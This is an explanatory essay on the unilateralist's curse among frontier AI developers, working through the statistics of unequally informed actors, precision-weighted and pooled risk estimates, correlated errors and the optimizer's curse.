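# Unequal information and judgment among developers of frontier AI

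## The assumption that all developers are equally informed

The unilateralist's curse arises when several actors can each take a risky step without the others' consent. Their opinions of the step will differ, and since one actor is enough to take it, the most optimistic actor decides for everybody. Such groups take too many risky steps, even if every member wants only the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is the standard account.

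Developers of frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of their day) are in roughly this position. A company or a state can decide by itself to train or deploy a more powerful system, and if that goes badly, others will be harmed too. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that existing institutions often limit the curse. For instance, a researcher who sends a promising malaria drug on for further testing can rely on the later stages to find possible side effects. Armstrong makes exceptions for rare but extreme disasters, weakly regulated fields, and new technologies, and future AI falls under all three.

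The standard account also assumes that all the actors are equally well informed, which is false of AI developers. Some companies have models that nobody outside the company has seen, while others are just starting. Some of the people who have thought hardest about the risk have no means of building AI.

### The basic model

In one hypothetical case from Bostrom and colleagues, twenty countries can each cool the planet by spraying sulphate aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues also give real cases. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, which many other people could have done, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large stretches of farmland.

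The mathematics is short. Call the risky step the initiative, and let V be its true value, the net good or harm it would do. There are N actors, and none of them knows V. Each sees V plus a random error, and each acts if the resulting estimate is above zero. The errors are independent of one another and all follow the same distribution; F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. Suppose V is negative, so that nobody should act. An actor holds back as long as its error does not exceed −V, which has probability F(−V). All N hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

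1 − F(−V)^N.

If V = −1 and errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, F(1) is about 0.841, so a single actor makes the mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor makes it is 29% with two actors, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. (With four it is 49.9%, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as passing 50%.) By contrast, if V = +1, a group of five misses out only if all five actors are too pessimistic at once, which happens about once in ten thousand times.

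The developers in this model are unselfish, and their estimates are too low as often as too high. But because one "yes" is enough, only the highest estimate matters, and the highest of five is on average about 1.16 above the truth. Economists call a similar problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

### The remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity." It holds that an actor that cares about the common good and finds it could act alone should make itself less likely to do so. The reduction should be large enough that, if everyone behaved that way, the group would do neither too much nor too little. They describe three ways to achieve this.

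The actors can share their data and reasoning before anyone decides, but talking takes time and effort, the actors may be unable to identify one another, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. People also continue to disagree after they have been fully briefed.

Failing that, each actor can raise its threshold and act only if its estimate is above some positive number. This helps because an actor's choice makes a difference only if all the others have declined, which is evidence that V is lower. If V comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the errors are independent and also have variance 1, and every actor knows all of this and knows that the others are using the same threshold, then the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With four actors and a threshold of 1, the chance that somebody takes a step worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, but a step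 worth +1 goes untaken about 6% of the time.

The actors can also keep their own opinions but defer in what they do, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go and abide by the result. Even an arbitrary rule helps, such as letting only the tallest actor decide, because the group is then no more prone to act than one person would be.

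For five actors with noise of 1, the model gives these chances that the initiative goes ahead:

| Rule | If V = −1 | If V = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 84% |
| Everyone uses the best common bar (about 1.13) | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Act on the average of all five estimates | 1% | 99% |

The principle fits awkwardly with history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has served humanity well. It points out that an earlier version of the argument, the working paper *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), admitted that under the principle, Galileo might have had to heed the Church. The working paper replies that people in the past may have deferred far too much for other reasons, in which case the curse pushed deference back towards the right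 level, and that we may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did damage. Both replies are possible, but neither comes with much evidence. In any case, the record of past mavericks is a weak guide to frontier AI if the worry is about a kind of disaster so rare that the record would hardly contain it.

### Where equal information comes in

The model assumes equal information by giving every actor's error the same distribution, F. Swapping any two actors would therefore leave the model unchanged, a property statisticians call exchangeability. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) make the same assumption about groups of forecasters in *Bias, Information, Noise*. Members of a group may give different forecasts, but their expected levels of error and information are the same. The paper makes this assumption because a separate set of parameters for each forecaster would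 leave too many to handle.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, a technical addendum to the original argument, states the assumption that the actors are "equally likely to see any given piece of evidence". *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a reply which shows that sensible actors would not simply follow their own estimates, still assumes that everyone receives an equally accurate signal. Work on AI has often made similar assumptions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to artificial general intelligence, has two symmetric players, and any difference in their beliefs about the danger is an ad hoc assumption.

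None of these writers thinks real developers are equally informed. In a note to the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues write that real actors will probably have different priors and overlapping information, and be uncertain how many of them there are. They add that a model could include all this but would be much more complicated.

### What it means to be better informed

"Better informed" can mean having more information, less noise or less bias. Satopää and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fair coin that is flipped twice, where forecasters must give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should answer 0.25. One who has seen the first toss should answer 0 after a tail and 0.5 after a head, and these answers vary with the outcome because the forecaster has part of the information. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one will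 also answer 0 or 0.5, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome. A forecaster who has seen no toss and believes the coin lands heads six times in ten will answer 0.36 every time, which is bias.

In the model of the curse, noise is the random error in an actor's estimate, measured by its standard deviation. Precision is one divided by the square of the noise, so noise of 0.5 gives a precision of 4 and noise of 2 gives a precision of 0.25. Bias is error that pushes an actor's estimates in one direction on average. The basic model has no bias, but if all five actors in the example overestimate V by half a point on average, the chance that at least one of them acts rises from 58% to 84%. The prior is what an actor believes about V before it sees its own evidence. An actor with noise of 1 and the prior used for the 0.54 and 1 figures should halve its raw estimate.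 Two actors with different priors can see the same evidence, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

Noise in this sense can arise because an actor has little evidence or because it has plenty and reads it badly. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) uses "judgment" for the second, the way an advisor responds to her evidence. A company might hold thousands of records of its models misbehaving in tests and explain each of them away. A careful forecaster might have read only what companies publish and drawn from it about as much as anyone could. Both would count as noisy in the formula. Sharing data fixes a lack of evidence but not poor judgment, which may be part of why full briefings so often fail to end disagreements.

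### What fails without the assumption

Once actors differ, each needs its own F, and the chance that at least one acts becomes

1 − F₁(−V) × F₂(−V) × … × F_N(−V).

With V = −1, an actor with noise of 0.5 makes the mistake about 2% of the time, and an actor with noise of 2 makes it 31% of the time. When noise differs between actors, the chance of a mistake depends on which actors are involved as well as how many.

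The remedies also work less well when actors are unequally informed. The bars of 0.54 and 1 are right only for actors with equal noise, and a well-informed actor and a badly informed one have no reason to share a bar. The simple average is the best joint estimate for equals, as Bostrom and colleagues say in another note to the working paper, but among unequals the more precise estimates deserve more weight. Letting the tallest decide does little harm when any actor would do as well as any other, but if they differ as much as the two just described, the group's chance of error is 2% or 31% depending on who is tallest. However, unequal actors can choose the decider on purpose, an option equals do not have. Even for identical actors, Armstrong thinks it plausible that giving them different roles would beat the best strategy they could all share.

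When Bostrom and colleagues discuss voting, they mostly imagine a vote among those able to take the step. They recognise that this biases the result towards going ahead, since it excludes people who never developed the ability because they thought the initiative a bad idea. This seems a real concern for frontier AI, where people who stayed out of the field because it looked too dangerous would have no vote. The vote could be extended to everyone competent to judge, but outsiders may lack a crucial fact, and sometimes nobody can supply it. The 2013 working paper gives the example of deciding whether to publish a method for making HIV spread through the air. People who do not know the method cannot fully judge the risk, and telling them would amount to publishing it.

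### Leading labs, late entrants and outside estimators

Three positions matter most among AI developers and those who watch them. The first is that of a leading lab, such as Anthropic, which has the most capable models, including ones it has not released. Until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the general public could not use any model in its Mythos line, and anyone who wanted to know how those models behaved had to rely on the company or on those it had given access.

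A developer that reaches a given capability after the leading labs can still be well informed. In June 2026, Microsoft launched seven models it had trained from scratch, including its first reasoning model, well over a year after other companies began selling reasoning models. But it had also been OpenAI's main partner.

The AI Futures Project is an outside estimator, meaning that it judges the risk but cannot build frontier AI. It writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop. In its earlier scenario, AI 2027, a single company dominates the American race. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published in 2026, that company has two rivals only a month behind, because by the time it was written several companies seemed to be competing for the lead.

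This raises two questions. The first is who should defer to whom. The leading labs have seen the most, but they don't necessarily have the best judgment and may have their own reasons to be hopeful, so their experience alone isn't enough reason for everyone to defer to them. The second is whether not knowing the number of capable actors (those able to take the step without anyone's consent) adds a further error to whatever each actor gets wrong about the risk. The right amount of caution depends on that number. An actor that thinks it is one of two, but is really one of four, will set its threshold for acting at about half the right level, however good its evidence about the danger.

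## How to combine risk estimates of unequal reliability

More reliable estimates should get more weight. The right weights are easy to calculate if the errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, and if somebody knows how noisy each estimate is. Estimates of AI risk probably violate all of these conditions to some degree, and some violations distort the combined estimate much more than others.

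### Weighting by precision

Suppose three actors estimate V, the true value of an initiative. A late entrant estimates +0.5, with noise of 2; a leading lab estimates −0.8, with noise of 0.5; and an outside estimator estimates −1.0, with noise of 1. If each relied on its own estimate, only the late entrant would want to proceed, and it could do so without anyone's permission.

To combine the estimates, give each one a weight w, and let the weights sum to one so that the result is still right on average. Because the errors are independent, the variance of the combined estimate is

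w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + w₃²σ₃²,

where σ is each actor's noise. Now move a sliver of weight from one estimate to another. Taking weight from estimate i lowers the variance at a rate of 2wᵢσᵢ², and giving it to estimate j raises the variance at a rate of 2wⱼσⱼ². At the best weights no such move helps, so wσ² must be the same for every estimate. Each weight is therefore proportional to 1/σ², which is the estimate's precision. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the estimates, p₁, p₂ and p₃ their precisions, and P the sum of the precisions, the combined estimate is

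(p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + p₃x₃) / P,

and its variance works out at 1/P. In other words, the precisions add. With normal errors this average captures everything the three figures reveal about V. With other errors it is still the best weighted average, though some cleverer method might beat it.

| | Estimate | Noise | Precision | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late entrant | +0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 5% |
| Leading lab | −0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 76% |
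| Outside estimator | −1.0 | 1 | 1 | 19% |

The weighted estimate is −0.78, with noise of 0.44. The simple average is −0.43, with noise of 0.76, which is worse than the leading lab's noise on its own. Both averages are negative, but going by these figures alone, the chance that the initiative is actually good is about 4% on the weighted estimate and 29% on the simple average. The outside estimator has four times the late entrant's weight in the weighted estimate, but a vote among capable actors would exclude it because it cannot build anything.

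A prior enters the formula as one more estimate. Someone who initially expects V to be around 0, with a variance of 1, adds an estimate of 0 with a precision of 1, which moves the answer from −0.78 to −0.65. Someone who starts at +1, and is as sure of that as the leading lab is of its own figure, ends up almost exactly at zero. Both accept the same three reports, so their answers differ only because their priors do.

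The group should count a shared prior only once. If all three actors begin with the prior of 0 and give their conclusions instead of their raw estimates, their reports will be +0.1, −0.64 and −0.5. Combining those as if they were separate evidence gives −0.49 with noise of 0.35, when the right answer is −0.65 with noise of 0.40. The result is too close to zero and too confident because it includes the prior three times. The same happens with any evidence that several actors have seen, such as a published safety test. *Combining Overlapping Information* is a study of this problem among experts whose opinions depend on information they share.

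### Correlated errors

Developers read the same papers, run many of the same tests and hire each other's staff, so when one is too hopeful, others probably are too. Forecasters in general have this problem. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that errors rarely fall on opposite sides of the truth, because forecasts usually draw on overlapping information and similar methods.

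For two estimates, Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, give the best weight on the first as

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. The formula goes back to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. Put the late entrant (noise 2) beside the outside estimator (noise 1), and the late entrant's weight becomes (1 − 2ρ)/(5 − 4ρ). That is 20% if the errors are independent, 12.5% at a correlation of 0.25, and zero at 0.5. At 0.8 it is −33%.

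Suppose the late entrant has no evidence of its own. It reads the outside estimator's report, misunderstands parts of it and announces a figure. Its error is then the outside estimator's error plus independent noise. If its error has twice the standard deviation of the outside estimator's, the correlation between the two errors is exactly 0.5. The late entrant's figure adds no information to the original report, so anyone who has the report should give that figure zero weight.

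When the correlation between their errors is above 0.5, the late entrant tends to exaggerate whatever error it shares with the outside estimator. If the late entrant is more optimistic, both are probably too optimistic, and the best estimate is lower than either of theirs. At a correlation of 0.8, for example, a late entrant's estimate of +0.5 and an outside estimate of −1.0 combine to −1.5, which is more pessimistic than the outside estimate alone.

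This is correct if the correlation really is 0.8, but it would be an unreliable basis for a safety decision. Negative weights are very sensitive to small mistakes, especially when the two estimates are similarly noisy. If their noise levels are 1.1 and 1, the noisier estimate should get a weight of 4% at a correlation of 0.9, −38% at 0.95, and −144% at 0.98. No realistic track record could distinguish these correlations. Negative weights also reward lying, since an actor that knew its weight was negative could win approval for a project by predicting disaster.

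Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero. Radchenko and colleagues find that this generally improves the combined forecast when the weights are estimated from data, though zero is an arbitrary limit and a different one often does better. Many forecasters go further and ignore correlations altogether. According to Wang and colleagues, large comparisons in 1974 and 1983 found that this worked better than allowing for correlations, because people estimate them so badly.

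Ignoring correlations is riskier when judging how much the number of sources adds. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If n sources are equally noisy and every pair has correlation ρ, the equivalent number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth slightly less than two. If a hundred researchers all formed their views from the same few published documents, those after the first two or three may add very little.

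### Bias

Precision weighting does not correct bias. If every actor's estimate is too high by the same amount, any weighted average of them is too high by that amount as well. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, where they combined published forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones with two automatic corrections. The combination improved on the published forecast in all seven zones when the corrections learned from final demand figures, but in only four when they learned from provisional figures that the grid operators later revised. A developer that judges its safety by the incidents reported so far could have a similar problem if the worst ones take longer to come to light.

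Pooling estimates can make a shared bias more dangerous. Suppose V is −0.3 and a hundred actors each have noise of 1 and a bias of +0.5. Each actor alone would wrongly favour the initiative 58% of the time. Their average has noise of only 0.1 but centres on +0.2, so a group that follows it would wrongly favour the initiative 98% of the time. If the group relies on the formula, it would also be very confident in its judgment. Bostrom and colleagues similarly expect majority voting to reduce bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent.

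When only one actor is biased, the bias in the combined estimate depends on that actor's weight. If the leading lab's figure is half a point too high, precision weighting raises the group's estimate by 0.38 points, while a simple average raises it by 0.17. It would therefore be a mistake to judge precision by consistency, since a lab whose estimates hardly vary may be consistently wrong. Counting the squared bias as part of the lab's error helps somewhat, cutting its weight in this case from 76% to 62%. But *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) points out that weights based on each estimator's own average error still ignore the errors that estimators share.

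A known bias is easy to remove. Forecasters do this by adding a constant to the formula and fitting it to past results. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that correcting predictable errors in the combined forecast can help more than combining the forecasts did. But this requires a series of past errors, which doesn't exist for AI catastrophes.

### When nobody knows the precisions

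The figures of 2, 0.5 and 1 are made up. In practice someone has to estimate them, perhaps from the actors' past predictions, and the estimates will be partly wrong.

Overstated precision has a limited effect in the three-actor example. If the late entrant overrates itself and claims to be as precise as the leading lab, and the others believe it, the combined estimate rises from −0.78 to −0.24 but stays negative. It would turn positive only if the late entrant claimed noise below about 0.35, when its true noise is nearly six times that. Such a claim would start to look odd, because two estimates that precise should rarely be 1.3 apart, but the disagreement would not show which of the two actors had overstated its precision.

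Small errors in the weights matter little in the example because the two better estimates agree. If the leading lab estimated +0.3 and the outside estimator −1.0, with no late entrant, the weighted estimate would be +0.04. Raising the lab's noise from 0.5 to 0.6 would change it to −0.04. When the reliable estimators disagree about whether to go ahead, a small error in the weights can change the decision.

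One response is to use a simple average, which works surprisingly well. Weights carefully estimated from past performance often do worse than equal weights, a finding economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Wang and colleagues cite the M4 forecasting competition, where a simple average of forecasts came third for yearly data.

Equal weights can do better than weights estimated from past predictions, partly because estimation adds random error. When two estimates are combined, a weight that is off by d raises the variance of the result by d² times the variance of the difference between the estimates. The error in equal weights is fixed at the distance between the best weight and one half, while the error in estimated weights is random and depends on the amount of data. If two independent forecasters have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, the best weights are 61% and 39%.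 These are so close to equal that estimated weights need roughly twenty past predictions from each forecaster to do better than equal weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes research showing that estimated weights can land further from the best weights than equal weights do. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises a 2009 paper by Smith and Wallis, whose explanation applies when the best weights are close to equal.

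The professional forecasters in this literature often have much the same data and training, whereas AI developers can differ widely in reliability. If a leading lab's estimate has noise of 0.5 and a late entrant's has noise of 2, they should get 94% and 6% of the weight, and even a crude guess at those weights will beat an equal split. The forecast combination puzzle is therefore a good reason to weight a panel of outside forecasters equally, but it gives little reason to count a newcomer's opinion as much as a leading lab's. Even among professionals, unequal weights can do better with enough data. Using the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, Radchenko and colleagues improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment.

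A compromise is to use weights halfway between the estimated ones and equal ones. In the three-actor example, this gives −0.60 with noise of 0.54, which gives up some precision but leaves the group less exposed if it has misjudged the lab. Another option is the median, which needs no weights. Here it is −0.8, and it would stay there if the late entrant said +5 instead of +0.5, while the simple average would rise to +1.07. With the median, however, two badly informed optimists could outvote one well-informed lab.

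### Combining probabilities of catastrophe

People who worry about AI usually state a probability of catastrophe rather than a value for V. Suppose a leading lab says 1% and an outside estimator says 10%. The linear pool averages the two probabilities, which gives 5.5%. The log-odds pool converts the probabilities to odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, averages the logarithms of those odds, and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 3.2%.

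If a catastrophe would be 25 times as bad as success would be good, the initiative is worth pursuing only when the chance of catastrophe is below about 3.8%. The linear pool's estimate is above that threshold and the log-odds pool's is below it, so the choice of pooling method can determine whether the initiative goes ahead.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* uses the same pair of numbers and argues for 5.5%. If one of the two experts is right, the other has nothing to add, and nobody can tell which is which, then the average of the probabilities is the correct answer. The same reasoning applies to scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Someone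 who accepted both figures and thought the two scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities should estimate the chance at 6%. Pooling the log odds would wrongly give 4.5%.

A single confident optimist also has less influence on the linear pool. If the lab said 0.01% instead of 1%, the linear pool would fall only to 5.0%, but the log-odds pool would fall to 0.3%. Whether the linear pool's resistance is a fault depends on why the lab is so confident. If the lab had seen decisive evidence of safety, its estimate should change the group's estimate a lot, and the linear pool would make little use of that evidence.

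Elkin and Pettigrew (2024) compare the two methods more formally in *Opinion Pooling*. The order in which experts pool their views and update on new evidence affects the linear pool's result but not the log-odds pool's. For example, if a test result is three times as likely when the danger is real, the linear pool gives 14.9% when the experts pool first and 14.0% when they update first, while the log-odds pool gives 9.1% either way. But Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this consistency is always desirable. An expert who expected the evidence has shown better judgment than one who did not, and should perhaps gain weight. Updating a linear pool shifts weight to that expert, whereas the log-odds pool keeps the weights fixed.

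Another problem with the log-odds pool is that, when there are more than two outcomes, it can change a probability that every forecaster agrees on. In one of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain will be heavy or light. Pooling all three outcomes gives a 52% chance of no rain. Similarly, a group's pooled chance of avoiding catastrophe could depend on how finely it divided catastrophes into types.

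The log-odds pool has the better record on ordinary questions. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reports that it consistently beats the linear pool on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, a forecasting site. This is evidence for the log-odds pool, but it comes from questions that have been settled, which are not much like the question of whether a catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity.

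Both methods go wrong if the two experts have independent evidence. The group should then add up the evidence, as it did with the precisions, and the result depends on the probability the experts started from. If both started at 50%, the lab's 1% and the outside estimator's 10% combine to about 0.1%. If both started at 10%, the outside estimator's evidence didn't change its estimate on balance, and the result is 1%. If both started at 1%, the same is true of the lab, and the result is 10%. The group can't tell these cases apart from the probabilities alone, without the reasoning behind them.

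Reliability enters either pool through the weights:

| Weight on the lab's 1% | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 80% | 2.8% | 1.6% |

For these two estimates, the weight given to the lab's estimate matters more than the choice of pool. With either pool, the initiative in the example above would be stopped at a weight of 20% and would go ahead at 80%.

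## Why the least reliable estimate is often the most optimistic

Weighting estimates by their precision helps only if the actors wait for the combined estimate before deciding. When each actor decides alone, the highest estimate determines the outcome, and if the actors differ in reliability, that estimate tends to come from one of the less reliable actors.

Suppose three actors can each go ahead with a harmful initiative, with V at −1. Two are careful, with noise of 0.5, and the third has noise of 2. If each follows its own estimate, a careful actor mistakenly goes ahead about 2% of the time and the noisy one 31%, as before. At least one of the three acts 34% of the time, and the noisy actor is one of them in nine out of ten of those cases. Sixteen careful actors together would create as much risk as the noisy one does alone.

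The gap grows as the initiative gets worse. The noisy actor is two and a half times as likely as a careful one to make the mistake at V = −0.5, 14 times as likely at V = −1, and about 5,000 times as likely at V = −2.

The noisy actor's mistakes are also bigger. When a careful actor wrongly favours the initiative, its estimate averages +0.19, so it is nearly indifferent and a conversation might change its mind. The noisy actor's wrong estimates in favour average +1.28, so it will think the case is strong. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved a similar result about scientific studies. Looking only at statistically significant findings exaggerates the effects, and the relative exaggeration is worse when studies have low power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect.

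Noise matters more as the number of actors rises. With one careful actor and one noisy actor, each has the higher estimate half the time. With ten of each, the highest estimate comes from a noisy actor about 98% of the time. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe a 1991 model by James March in which firms compete to finish first. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is likely to be the firm with the most variable results, whatever its average. Similarly, a noisy actor can be dangerous even if it tends to be pessimistic. If the noisy actor above underestimated V by half a point on average, it would still make the mistake 23% of the time, ten times as often as a careful actor.

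The noisy actor is as likely to have the lowest of the three estimates as the highest (about 45% of the time each). But an actor with a very low estimate does nothing, and the others remain free to act. If V were +1, the noisy actor would wrongly decline 31% of the time, but the group would miss out only if all three actors declined, which would happen about once in six thousand times. If every actor had a veto, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council do, the lowest estimate would decide the outcome instead. Bostrom and colleagues count this as a form of the same curse. With three vetoes and V at +1, somebody would wrongly block the initiative 34% of the time, and it would usually be the noisy actor.

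### The optimizer's curse

In a closely related result from decision analysis, *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect that option to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth 0 and the estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With thirty options, it averages about 2.

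Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, because the best option then often has the highest estimate even without a lucky error. If the three true values are one unit apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54, not 0.22 as the original paper reported, according to Smith and Winkler's correction (2007).

In the unilateralist's curse, several actors judge a single option. They are all estimating the same V, so their estimates differ only because of error. With the two careful actors and the noisy one, the highest estimate is on average 0.96 above the truth. If all three were careful, it would be 0.42 above.

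*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper from 2007, stresses that the curse is about excessive optimism, not bad decisions. That is right if the estimates are equally noisy and there is no other reason to prefer one option, because the highest estimate still marks the best choice. With unequal noise, the choice itself can be wrong. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box is labelled 50, which is exact. The other nine are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each of these labels can be off by up to 19 coins either way. The box labelled 60 looks best, but the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine, so all five boxes with labels above 50 held fewer coins than the box with the exact label.

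### When a higher estimate is worse news

A very high estimate can be a worse sign than a fairly high one. Denrell and Liu's *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012) shows a similar result for performance. In their model, as Liu and Tsay describe it, success depends on merit and on how strongly early luck feeds on itself, the way a popular song attracts more listeners. If people differ less in merit than in how much their luck is amplified, the top performers tend to be those with the most amplified luck, and people just below the top have the highest expected merit. Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American music charts between 1980 and 2008. After a top-20 hit, an act's next single typically peaked at number 40 to 45, and acts that had reached only 22 to 30 had the best prospects.

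The same thing can happen with estimates of V. A listener might hear an estimate without knowing whether it came from an actor with noise of 0.5 or one with noise of 4, with each equally likely to be the source. The listener's prior for V has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Reported estimate | Chance it came from the noisy actor | Listener's best estimate of V |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 28% | 0.59 |
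| +2 | 54% | 0.79 |
| +3 | 88% | 0.43 |
| +4 | 99% | 0.26 |

A listener should be less hopeful after hearing an estimate of +4 than after hearing an estimate of +1, because the +4 almost certainly came from the actor that knows very little.

This reversal requires large differences in reliability. If the noisy actor's noise were 2, the last column would barely dip, and if everyone had the same normally distributed noise, a higher estimate would always be a better sign. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that the shape of the error distribution also matters. The paper simulates 50 firms, each with high or low skill and a fixed amount of luck, and repeatedly replaces the worst-performing tenth. With normally distributed luck, the share of skilled firms kept rising. With long-tailed luck, where extreme values are much more common, the share rose at first and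 then fell back towards the original half, because the firms that lasted longest were mostly the extremely lucky ones. Mixing normal errors of many different sizes can produce a long-tailed distribution, so unequal reliability is a reason to expect one.

Selection worked well with both kinds of luck when the firms' luck changed every round. A developer that has been right on many separate questions has therefore given better evidence of its judgment than one that owes its position to a single early bet.

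### Actors that know they are unreliable

So far every actor has taken its own estimate at face value. One objection is that an actor that knows its evidence is poor should rely mostly on its prior, so its final beliefs should vary less than a well-informed actor's. If so, the extreme optimists should be the well-informed actors.

The adjustment is also Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse. An unbiased estimate is right on average for any given true value. But decision-makers don't know the true value, so they need to work out which values are likely given the estimate. They can do this by treating the prior as one more estimate and weighting it by its precision, as before.

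With a prior standard deviation of 1, the careful actor gives its own estimate a weight of 0.8, and the noisy actor gives its own only 0.2. Over many initiatives drawn from that prior, the careful actor's final beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.89 and the noisy actor's 0.45, so the objection is correct on this point.

Whether it makes the noisy actor safe depends on the prior mean. If that is −0.5, the noisy actor goes ahead only when its raw estimate is above +2. When V is −1, this requires an error above +3, or one and a half standard deviations, which happens about 7% of the time. If the prior mean is +0.5, the noisy actor goes ahead on any raw estimate above −2, so with the same V it wrongly acts about 69% of the time. The table gives the chance of wrongly acting when V is −1, assuming that everyone has the same prior and nobody adjusts further for what the others have decided.

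| Prior mean | Each careful actor | Noisy actor | At least one of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2% |
| −0.5 | 1% | 7% | 9% |
| 0 | 2% | 31% | 34% |
| +0.5 | 4% | 69% | 72% |

With a prior mean of 0, the figures are the same as for actors that take their estimates at face value, because pulling a number towards zero never changes its sign. The prior makes little difference to the careful actors, but it largely determines what the noisy one does, because the noisy one's evidence is too weak to outweigh it. If the noise were 5 instead of 2, the noisy actor would make the mistake 0.3% of the time with a prior mean of −0.5 and 99% of the time with a prior mean of +0.5.

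Even a sceptical prior doesn't make the noisy actor safer than a careful one in every respect. Across all initiatives drawn from the prior with mean −0.5, the noisy actor goes ahead with 13% and a careful actor with 29%, but each goes ahead with a harmful initiative about 5% of the time. The extra initiatives that the noisy actor rejects are therefore mostly good ones. The careful actor's mistakes also tend to be less harmful. At V = −0.1 it wrongly goes ahead 33% of the time, compared with 15% for the noisy actor, but at V = −1 the noisy actor is more than five times as likely to do so.

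A sceptical prior must also be fairly firm to give much protection against the mistake. A standard deviation of 1 implies that V is unlikely to be far from zero, but people disagree about whether frontier AI will bring enormous benefits or human extinction. If the standard deviation is 3, the noisy actor gives its own estimate a weight of 0.69. It then makes the mistake 27% of the time with a prior mean of −0.5 and 35% of the time with +0.5, both close to the original 31%.

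Finally, the actor has to know how noisy its estimate is. If the true noise is 2 but the actor believes it is 0.5, it will give its estimate a weight of 0.8 when it should give it 0.2. With the firm prior of −0.5, this raises its chance of making the mistake from 7% to 29%. If the prior mean is +0.5, however, overconfidence lowers the chance from 69% to 33%, because that prior is so misleading that even poor evidence is better.

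The least reliable actor is therefore especially dangerous if it doesn't recognise how noisy its estimates are, or if its prior favours building. Much of the danger remains if its prior is neutral or very vague. The actor largely avoids the problem only if it knows its estimates are noisy and has a firm, sceptical prior.

### Which case AI developers are in

Research on forecasting gives some reason to expect that people won't fully recognise the noise in their own estimates. *From Noise to Bias* presents a model and five experiments on how people select new products and forecast demand for them. It argues that people use their own noisy reading of the evidence as their forecast, without allowing enough for its uncertainty. Their forecasts are unbiased when they consider products in isolation, but they can overestimate demand when they also choose between products.

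Professional forecasters may do the same. Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes a study by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang. They examined three years of interest-rate and inflation forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal* and found that the experts who became well known for a big success against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the long term. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to signals make more extreme predictions, so they are more likely to be right when something extreme happens.

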